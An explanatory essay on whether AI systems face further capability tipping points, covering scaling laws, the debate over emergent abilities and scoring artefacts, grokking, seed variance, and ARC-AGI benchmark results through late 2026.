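# Whether AI has further capability tipping points ahead: abstract reasoning, rare cases in driving, and thresholds not yet foreseen

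## What is a capability tipping point, and what would count as a new one?

A capability tipping point is a point at which a modest improvement in an AI system greatly changes what it can do or be used for. Other technologies show the same pattern. The business professor Ethan Mollick gives the example of digital cameras in *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a 2024 post on his site One Useful Thing. The cameras were a niche product while their resolution slowly improved, and they took over the market within a couple of years once their pictures were about as good as a Polaroid's.

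A nuclear chain reaction is a starker example. In a lump of uranium, each neutron leads on average to *k* more neutrons. If *k* is 0.99, fewer than one neutron in 20,000 remains after a thousand rounds, and the reaction has died out. If *k* is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 21,000 times over the same thousand rounds. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the second has a little more uranium. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the question in its title with "Probably" and calls this kind of change a "threshold effect."

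AI systems have several times gained an ability quickly after years of failing at it. People disagree about whether more such changes lie ahead and whether current methods will bring them. Solving unfamiliar abstract puzzles and coping with rare situations on the road have long been near the centre of the dispute, because sceptics said early on that both were out of reach.

### How developers train a large model

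Most of these systems are built on a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, developers give the network very large amounts of text, images or other data and have it repeatedly predict, say, the next word. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely.

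Developers choose a model's training data and learning procedure, but they don't enter facts one by one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, gives the example that no programmer tells the model that apples grow on trees, yet it learns this in training. Developers find out what the trained model can do by trying it, so its abilities can surprise them.

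The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward, for instance by being rewarded when its answer to a maths problem passes a check. Once the model is in use, developers can also use test-time reasoning, which lets it work through intermediate steps before it answers but takes more computation per question.

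Scaling means improving a model by using more data, parameters and computation while keeping the method much the same. According to If Anyone Builds It, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Bengio and colleagues write that for most of the past decade, progress came largely from bigger training runs. More recently, researchers have made more of their gains by letting models reason for longer and training them to do it well. People disagree about whether this still counts as scaling.

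### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws describe a model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, the loss on that word is −log₂ *p*. The loss is 1 bit if the probability was one in two, and 2 bits if it was one in four. Averaging this over many words gives the model's average loss.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how this average falls as scale grows. A common form is

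L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Researchers train a batch of small models, fit the other numbers to the results, and read off the loss they should expect from a much larger model. E is a floor that no amount of scale removes, since text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink at a steady but unhurried rate. With α at 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters halve the term A/N^α, and the next halving takes another tenfold increase.

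*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) as the classic papers on scaling laws. Some of the trends in the 2020 paper held over a more than ten-millionfold range, but "law" is still a strong word for them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's reliance on scale, objects in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that they are not laws like gravity but observations that might stop holding.

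Even if the scaling laws hold, they don't predict when a model will gain a particular ability. Very little text on the internet depends on adding three-digit numbers, so a model's average error can fall smoothly while its arithmetic stays very poor or suddenly becomes good. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how, as average error falls, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few.

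Researchers have tried to predict task performance by first predicting the loss and then estimating performance from it. This sometimes works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in 39% of cases. They also found that harmless-looking changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

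*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a curve, set by the training data, that links a model's loss to its ability. The loss determines where the model sits on the curve, and the scaling law gives the computation needed to get there. The curve varies greatly from task to task, and it holds only while the mix of pretraining data stays the same. So a developer can know quite precisely how much computation the next reduction in loss will take, but have only a rough idea of what abilities it will bring. Later training makes ability even harder to predict, because it can produce very different performance in models that used similar amounts of computation in pretraining.

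### Three things people call a tipping point

A good deal of confusion comes from using one phrase for three events.

The easiest to see is a sharp rise in a test score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems, and sometimes a score that has sat near the bottom for years shoots up. (Researchers call abilities that appear this way "emergent", and dispute how many of the jumps are real.)

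Another kind of tipping point is a real change in how a system solves problems. The usual sign is better generalisation, meaning better performance on cases that differ from those in training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described one such change in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1 had learned from a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web text. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude statistical regression, though that exact problem had not been in its training data.

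The third event is a threshold of use, where a system becomes good enough to work without a person watching. This threshold depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 exchange with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that agents which write research reports had proved more useful than agents which shop. A poor draft does little harm, while a wrong purchase wastes money. The two accordingly discuss reliability as something to measure separately from capability. A tool reaches a lower threshold when it becomes worth using with supervision. For Mollick, this happened when newer models could transcribe data from an old PDF, though he still checked the results.

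Each event can happen without the other two. Imagine a hospital with a system that translates patient leaflets, each twenty sentences long.

Suppose a leaflet passes the hospital's benchmark only if all twenty of its sentences are translated correctly. The old version of the system got 90% of sentences right, and a new version gets 98%. If errors fall at random, the share of leaflets that pass rises from 0.9²⁰, about 12%, to 0.98²⁰, about 67%. The system translates the way it always did, even though this jump looks like a breakthrough on a chart. About a third of the leaflets contain an error, so a human translator still reads every one.

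Now suppose that retraining leads the system to work out the grammar of each sentence instead of combining remembered phrases, so it can handle sentences quite unlike its training data. The hospital's leaflets are all routine, and the old method already handled them well, so the score barely changes and the translator keeps reading the output. Nobody notices the new ability unless somebody tests the system on an unusual sentence.

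Finally, suppose the system already makes an error in only one leaflet in 900, while the hospital's own translators make one in 1,000. An update improves the system's rate to one in 1,100. Its benchmark score rises from 99.89% to 99.91%, and it translates the same way as before. But the hospital's rule is that translations from a machine more accurate than the staff can be used unchecked, so the hospital stops paying people to check them.

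### The argument that more lie ahead

An edge case is a rare situation that a system's designers did not plan for or that its training data hardly covers. AutoTrader's *Edge cases are the final frontier for self driving vehicles* (2025), which draws on the Canadian researcher Krzysztof Czarnecki, mentions a vehicle with a loose wheel and a person hanging off the back of a bus. Each kind of edge case is very unlikely on a given trip, but there are so many kinds that together they are common enough to matter. This is called a long tail. If there were 10,000 kinds and each turned up once in ten million miles, a car would meet one every thousand miles on average. Marcus, writing in Communications of the ACM, also expects edge cases in medicine and in humanoid robots.

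Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* groups abstract puzzles with edge cases as problems of learning from few examples. Both require the learner to handle situations the examples don't cover. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, and a person can work out the rule behind a puzzle in ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, from a couple of samples.

The argument for expecting further tipping points then goes like this:

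1. Scaling has already brought abilities that few people expected.
2. Failures at abstract reasoning and at edge cases look like earlier failures that went away.
3. So current approaches may overcome these failures too.
4. Further thresholds may also exist that nobody has named.

Amodei told Patel that people kept announcing barriers, saying that models could manage syntax but not meaning, or that they could not reason. He said these barriers "end up kind of dissolving within the big blob of compute".

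The claim about unexpected abilities is the most secure of the four, though there is dispute over how much scale contributes to them. Amodei says that the general pace was about what he expected, but that he is not sure he would have predicted the success at writing code. We would expect this if average error is predictable but individual abilities are not.

The argument rests mostly on a claimed analogy with past failures. A bet shows both the appeal of that analogy and its weakness. In 2022, an image generator asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick would often put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader of the blogger Scott Alexander thought the error was fundamental, because such systems had no internal model of the world. Alexander bet that the problem would be gone within three years, and in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) he reported that it was. Marcus, in *Scott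 Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had met the specific terms of the bet but denied that this settled the older problem of building wholes correctly out of their parts. Alexander had himself tried a prompt with more elements, and the winning system got it wrong.

Systems stopped failing the listed prompts, but their open-ended ability was still incomplete. Alexander thinks the remaining gap is a matter of degree, and that systems will match ever deeper patterns until they can match the ones humans do. Past successes are good evidence about abstract reasoning and rare cases in driving if he is right, but much weaker evidence if the gap is a difference in kind.

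Lists of dissolved barriers also have a selection problem, because people draw them up afterwards and leave out the barriers still standing. Amodei concedes that some barriers were real, including the need for data. Patel asked him why the present gap should be the last, since each time one closes, people notice something else that human workers do and models cannot. That is a good objection to the idea that the work is nearly finished, and a decent reason to believe in thresholds that nobody has named.

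Edge cases may differ importantly from earlier failures because a computer can check a maths answer instantly but has no equally convenient way to check driving on the open road. Narayanan thinks systems can learn to handle edge cases, but that much of the learning has to happen on real tasks, which limits its speed. Cotra asked him whether skills gained more easily, from games, code and simulations, might carry over to those tasks. He agreed that substantial carry-over would count against his view. This is one of the few points on which the two sides have named the evidence that would change their minds.

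If Anyone Builds It supports the possibility of unforeseen thresholds by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain has much the same layout as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew little by little, and at some point this produced a species that could reach the Moon. Nobody knows which change mattered. Perhaps several faculties each had to be good enough, in which case an AI system might lack only one, such as long-term memory, and change a great deal once it gained it. The comparison is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not much more. Nobody has a number for intelligence comparable to *k*, which a physicist can calculate for a lump of uranium. Humans are also a single example, and language and accumulated culture may explain much of what they achieved.

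Two views reject different parts of the argument. Marcus holds that these failures come from the present kind of system and that reliable AI will probably require genuinely new ideas. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that progress reaches the world gradually and that there is no capability threshold at which sudden impacts begin.

Both views allow for some kinds of tipping point. Marcus could accept that a new method will one day bring a sharp change, and Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that such a method might be only a few years away. Narayanan and Kapoor write that different fields cross a threshold of useful products at very different times, but they deny that there is a single threshold for everything at once.

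### What would count as a new one

A large gain in capability counts as a tipping point only if a modest improvement caused it. If a developer rebuilds a system from the ground up and it then does far more, the gain doesn't count, because the change that caused it was also large.

The evidence to look for also depends on the kind of change. A jump in a score means most when researchers chose the measure beforehand, and even then it only suggests that something else has changed. For a change in how a system solves problems, the best evidence is success on tasks devised after training ended, of a type the developers had not specially prepared it for. A threshold of use is crossed only if people have stopped supervising the system under ordinary conditions and failures are no more frequent or serious than when people did the work.

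A system could do well on abstract puzzles and fail at driving, or the reverse, because the puzzles mainly test how it solves problems and driving mainly tests whether it can operate without human supervision.

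## Why can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, gathered dozens of cases in which language models had abruptly become good at something. Using mostly published results, they plotted each model's score on a task against the amount of computation used to train it. On many tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing through several tenfold increases in computation, then rose steeply.

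"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, because their performance showed no upward trend.

One of the tasks was to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, the amount used for the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. The threshold therefore depended on the model family as well as the task.

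Another task, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two different sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected the problem was that their model read text in only one direction, and they suggested building one of similar size that read in both. But a larger one-directional model, Google's PaLM, later beat guessing with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

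On 14 other tasks, however, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason.

### How a scoring rule makes a jump

Three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how people had marked the answers. They started from tasks marked like the hospital's leaflets, where a single error fails the whole answer. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole task right is *p*¹⁰.

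| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting the whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step task that counts as correct only if every step is right, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.5 to 0.8 gets three more steps right on average but adds only 11 percentage points to the score. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55 points, even though it gets less than one more step right on average.

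The same arithmetic turns a smooth scaling law into a jump in the success rate on the whole task. If the loss on each step halves four times, from 1 bit to a sixteenth of a bit, the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18%, 42% and then 65%.

Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with a 0.1% success rate has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A zero would make it look the same on a chart as a model that can't do any of the steps.

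Multiple-choice questions produce jumps in another way, because the model earns a point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. On a question with two options, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% raises the score from zero to one. If many questions are about equally hard, the model will start getting them right at about the same scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a test that combines easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold.

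Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. They saw the familiar jump when they marked each answer as simply right or wrong. When they marked the same answers by how many digits were wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the right-or-wrong marking but set many more questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

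"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, the collection of over 200 tasks from which many of the claimed jumps came. More than 92% of those jumps appeared under two marking rules, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, the paper produced a jump deliberately, using simple image-copying networks whose errors shrank steadily with size. When a copy counted as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff, the networks appeared to gain a new ability suddenly. This is good evidence that a marking rule can create a jump, but it doesn't show which of the earlier jumps were created that way.

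The formula treats errors as independent, which they concede isn't really true. A model that hasn't learned to carry digits will make several mistakes in the same sum, while one that has will make none. When errors bunch like this, the score for the whole task rises less steeply than *p*¹⁰. They also write that they don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities, but dispute some of the published examples.

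So the formula removes the mystery from many jumps, because nothing unusual has to happen inside the model. It doesn't remove the practical effect. A bank account number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, and for a job like that, all-or-nothing is the correct way to mark. A system that finishes the job 0.1% of the time is worthless, while one that finishes it 90% of the time may well be worth using with supervision. The person using it has seen a real change, even if the developer has only seen a steady decline in errors. (The longer the task, the more strongly this applies.)

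### Jumps that survive gentler marking

If the jumps came only from how tests are scored, they would all disappear under a measure that gives credit for small improvements. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models to test this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted scores against pretraining loss rather than model size, because a small model trained on plenty of data can beat a larger one trained on little.

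Their three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and were trained on up to three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Another 28 models were smaller or trained on less data. All the models were trained on the same mix of English and Chinese text and scored on the same 12 tests.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. The other four consisted of exam questions and school maths problems, in English and in Chinese, and here the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Then their scores began to climb. (Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 2.2 is about 3.2 bits. A model would have that loss if it gave every correct next token a probability of one in nine.)

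They then re-marked the exam questions with two continuous measures, and the threshold stayed where it was. One was the probability the model gave to the right option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score, but the jumps had disappeared in their results.

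Du and colleagues reply that a model's Brier score can improve without its ability improving. Suppose each question has four options, each equally likely to be right. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge of the subject, and scores began to fall below that level at the same loss as before.

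This is a serious reply, but it supports a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump. Scores were flat while loss was above the threshold and rose gradually once loss fell below it. Like other links between loss and ability, the figure of 2.2 holds only for one mix of data and one way of splitting text into tokens.

### Networks that memorise first and generalise later

A network can also change how it solves a problem long after its score on the training data has stopped improving. Power, Burda and colleagues named this delayed generalisation in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small network, with about 400,000 parameters, to do division on a clock with 97 hours. On this clock, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which is one hour past a full turn. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order, and trained on half of the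 9,312 possible problems.

Within 1,000 training steps, the model got nearly all of those problems right. On the other half, which it had not seen, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and it came close to a perfect score only after nearly a million. It had memorised the answers early and found the pattern much later. The late rise looks almost vertical on the usual chart because the axis for training steps is logarithmic, but it took up most of the training run.

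Grokking was typical when the network had barely enough examples to find the pattern. With more data, the two scores tended to rise together. On a more complicated formula, the network never found the pattern within the training allowed, even with 95% of the answers to learn from.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They timed how long small networks took to learn clock division and to memorise an equal amount of random data. The smaller networks were slow to memorise, so they found the pattern first and generalised without delay. As networks grew, memorising sped up more than generalising did, and the delay appeared roughly where the two times crossed.

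All this concerns toy problems that a network trains on thousands of times, whereas a large language model typically trains on most of its data about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved during training. They found that the model's loss on particular groups of training text levelled off well before its scores on related test questions rose, and that the delay was longer for harder material. They found no single moment at which the model as a whole passed from memorising to generalising.

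The delay is plausible, but the sharpness of those rises is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues sorted the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, and any group sorted that way will show a rise at about that point.

### The luck of the training run

Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. The random seed is a number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Two runs can have different seeds but the same model size, data and settings.

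Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

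Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A lab that trains one model at each size will most likely see two failures followed by two successes. Its chart will then show a sudden jump between the second and third sizes, even though the chance of success rose with each increase in size. Another lab using different random seeds may see the jump one size earlier or later.

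Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters when they scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst digit, a continuous measure, so strict scoring didn't create them. Networks with fewer than three layers never learned to add the longer numbers, whatever the random seed. But some networks succeeded at sizes well below those at which success became usual.

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost far too much, so researchers approximated it using Qwen2.5, a family of already trained models. They reset part of the network to random values and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the scores of copies with half a billion parameters fell into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Copies with 1.5 billion parameters consistently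 scored around 25% or better.

These clusters differed mostly in whether a copy gave a valid answer to a multiple-choice question at all, which is a modest ability. This also matters for the loss threshold, because part of the rise that Du and colleagues saw on exam questions may have come from models learning how multiple choice works. Their maths problems weren't multiple choice, but those are the ones they didn't re-mark with a continuous measure.

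### Looking inside the models

The best evidence so far that some jumps are real comes from work on what changes inside a network. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of language models with many copies saved during training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8 again, and had to supply the 9.

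The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed tiny for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Because probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this. The timing of the jump varied with the random seed, and some of the smaller models never made it. At the two largest sizes, all ten did, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

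The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads drew on all the earlier words almost equally. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous word and another on the word to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues then transplanted the later attention patterns into a copy of the model from just before the jump, leaving its parameters unchanged, and recovered most of the missing performance. This experiment showed that the change in attention can produce the improvement, which a chart of the two occurring together could not show.

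Many sudden jumps can also look like steady improvement. If a model picks up thousands of small skills at different moments, its overall loss will seem to fall smoothly even if it learns each skill all at once. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated the loss into the parts that came from groups of similar examples, and found sudden gains throughout training that the average did not show.

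It is not yet known how much of this holds for the largest models. Baherwani and colleagues tested elementary tasks on models with no more than a billion parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores for a slightly larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, varied greatly across eight seeds, even when every run used the data in the same order.

There is also weak evidence that luck matters less as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds came to resemble each other again late in training, while smaller ones never did. But they compared next-word predictions, not abilities, and nobody is likely to train a leading model 200 times to test whether the same holds for abilities.

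*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

### What a score near zero can mean

Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models couldn't yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, many of which involved abstract reasoning, such as chess and hard maths. How hopeful we should be about such a task depends on why the models score so low on it.

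If all-or-nothing marking is hiding progress, partial credit will reveal it. Two models might both score zero on 100 ten-step problems, even though one gets half of the steps right and the other only a tenth. The first could be fairly close to a useful success rate, while the second is a long way off. In such cases, forecasters at least have something to measure before the score jumps.

A loss threshold is less helpful, because partial-credit scores also stay flat. A score at the level of guessing is then almost no evidence of whether the ability is close, far away or never coming. Du and colleagues warn that further tipping points at larger scales are not guaranteed.

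Grokking suggests that an ability might appear with more training, without making the network larger, and that a network may keep learning after it scores perfectly on its training data. Still, the network that learned clock division trained on half of all possible problems. When the training data hardly cover a situation, they may not contain enough of a pattern to learn, and Wei and colleagues thought that models might never improve much on tasks very unlike their training data.

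If seeds matter, one failed run is weak evidence that a model of that size can't do the task. Even if 30% of runs would succeed, three in a row will fail about a third of the time. A developer could reasonably try again or train a slightly larger model to improve the odds, but no number of attempts will help if the model is below the minimum size.

Sometimes a jump comes from a change in how people prompt the model. Bengio and colleagues note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. But in results collected by Wei and colleagues, step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting on maths problems only once models had about 100 billion parameters. Progress on a task can therefore depend on a new method that works only above a certain model size.

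## Have AI systems passed the abstract reasoning tests built to resist them?

The best-known test of abstract reasoning is ARC-AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet started it in 2019 with a set of puzzles, and it now includes games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

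### Puzzles that knowledge doesn't help with

In a typical puzzle, the solver sees three pairs of coloured grids. In the first grid of each pair, green lines wander over a black background, and some of them close into loops. The second grid is the same except that the black cells inside the loops have turned yellow. The solver then gets a new grid, with green lines in new places, and has to produce its partner. Nobody states the rule, which is to fill in whatever the lines enclose, so a line with a gap in it gets no yellow. Every cell has to be right. (Solvers get two attempts, because a few puzzles are ambiguous.)

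*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the latest version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from version 1. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object holds together when it moves or that a closed shape has an inside. They involve no language or facts about the world, so a system trained on most of the internet should gain nothing from that data.

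Chollet argued in 2019 that we should judge intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not by how skilled it already is. If a program becomes superhuman at Go through enormous amounts of practice, we still know little about how it would cope with an unfamiliar game. So he gave each puzzle its own rule. Remembering the puzzle about loops doesn't help with one about reflecting a shape, and three examples are far too few for learning that depends on masses of data. The Foundation also keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private.

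Version 2, which the Foundation released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A solver might have to apply several rules in order, or work out that a shape stands for an instruction. People take about five minutes on average.

### Games with no instructions

Version 3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a newcomer sees only coloured blocks and has to experiment to find out which are dangerous. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

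The designers counted two games as too alike if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. They made the first level of each game an easy tutorial and had later levels combine what the player had learned.

The score depends on how many moves a system makes compared with people playing for the first time. Thinking is free. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the system takes *a*, it scores

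(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. On a level with a baseline of 10 moves, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The Foundation stops a system that has used five times the human number, so anything slower scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last gets 10/15 of the marks, or 67%.

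This scoring heavily penalizes slow learners and, like all-or-nothing marking, can make progress look sudden. A system that finished every level of every game in four times the human number of moves would score about 6%. A system could therefore have a fair amount of ability and still score near zero on version 3.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Language models made almost no progress on version 1 for four years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Programs built specially for the puzzles did better. The winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and an entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5%.

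Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%.

Version 2 of ARC-AGI brought scores back down. The sceptical forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* recommended the version 2 leaderboard, and later the version 3 leaderboard, as the best measure of progress towards AGI its author knew of. This recommendation is useful because a sceptic chose the measure while scores were still low.

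Scores on ARC-AGI-2 soon rose. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Models without the contest's limits on computation were already doing better. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% and that Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%. The post's author had not thought a score that high was possible, and predicted that no system would ever pass 95%.

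Contest entries caught up within a year. In the results that the Foundation announced on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and four teams passed the 85% mark that nobody had reached in the two previous contests (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). These systems can't use GPT or Claude because ARC Prize doesn't allow internet access during the evaluation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model that ran on four graphics chips for up to twelve hours.

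Scores on version 3 rose faster still, but they depend on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test. With the Foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. With what the Foundation calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record of a long game instead of cutting off the beginning.

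| Model | Scores reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | none reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | none reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | none reported |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at the launch in March. Its successor, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal.

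The ARC Prize Foundation had said that a system would beat version 3 when it matched human efficiency on private games it hadn't seen before. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the Foundation, which had expected even a system that could finish the games to need many more moves than a person. The Foundation writes that Astra "clears this bar", but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

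AI systems have passed all three versions, if we allow the adapter for version 3. How much that tells us depends on the models' training, the help they had, and which people they are compared with.

### How much the models had seen before

The Foundation thinks models had absorbed versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI in training. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as plain grids of numbers and didn't name the test or say which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code.

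The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC puzzles, many of which are public. That doesn't show that it included the private ones. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes how training can prepare a model for the private puzzles without a leak. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, a new private one will usually resemble something the model has practised. The Foundation believes that this has happened with both versions, whether or not any developer intended it, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to scores.

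The o3 result has a similar weakness. OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when the score came out. The released o3 was a different model from the preview, so its 3% on version 2 isn't directly comparable with the earlier result. Still, such a low score is hard to reconcile with a general ability to work out new rules. Contest teams openly describe their preparation, and the 2025 winners trained on synthetic puzzles they had generated. High scores on versions 1 and 2 show that a system can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, but Chollet wanted to test much more than that.

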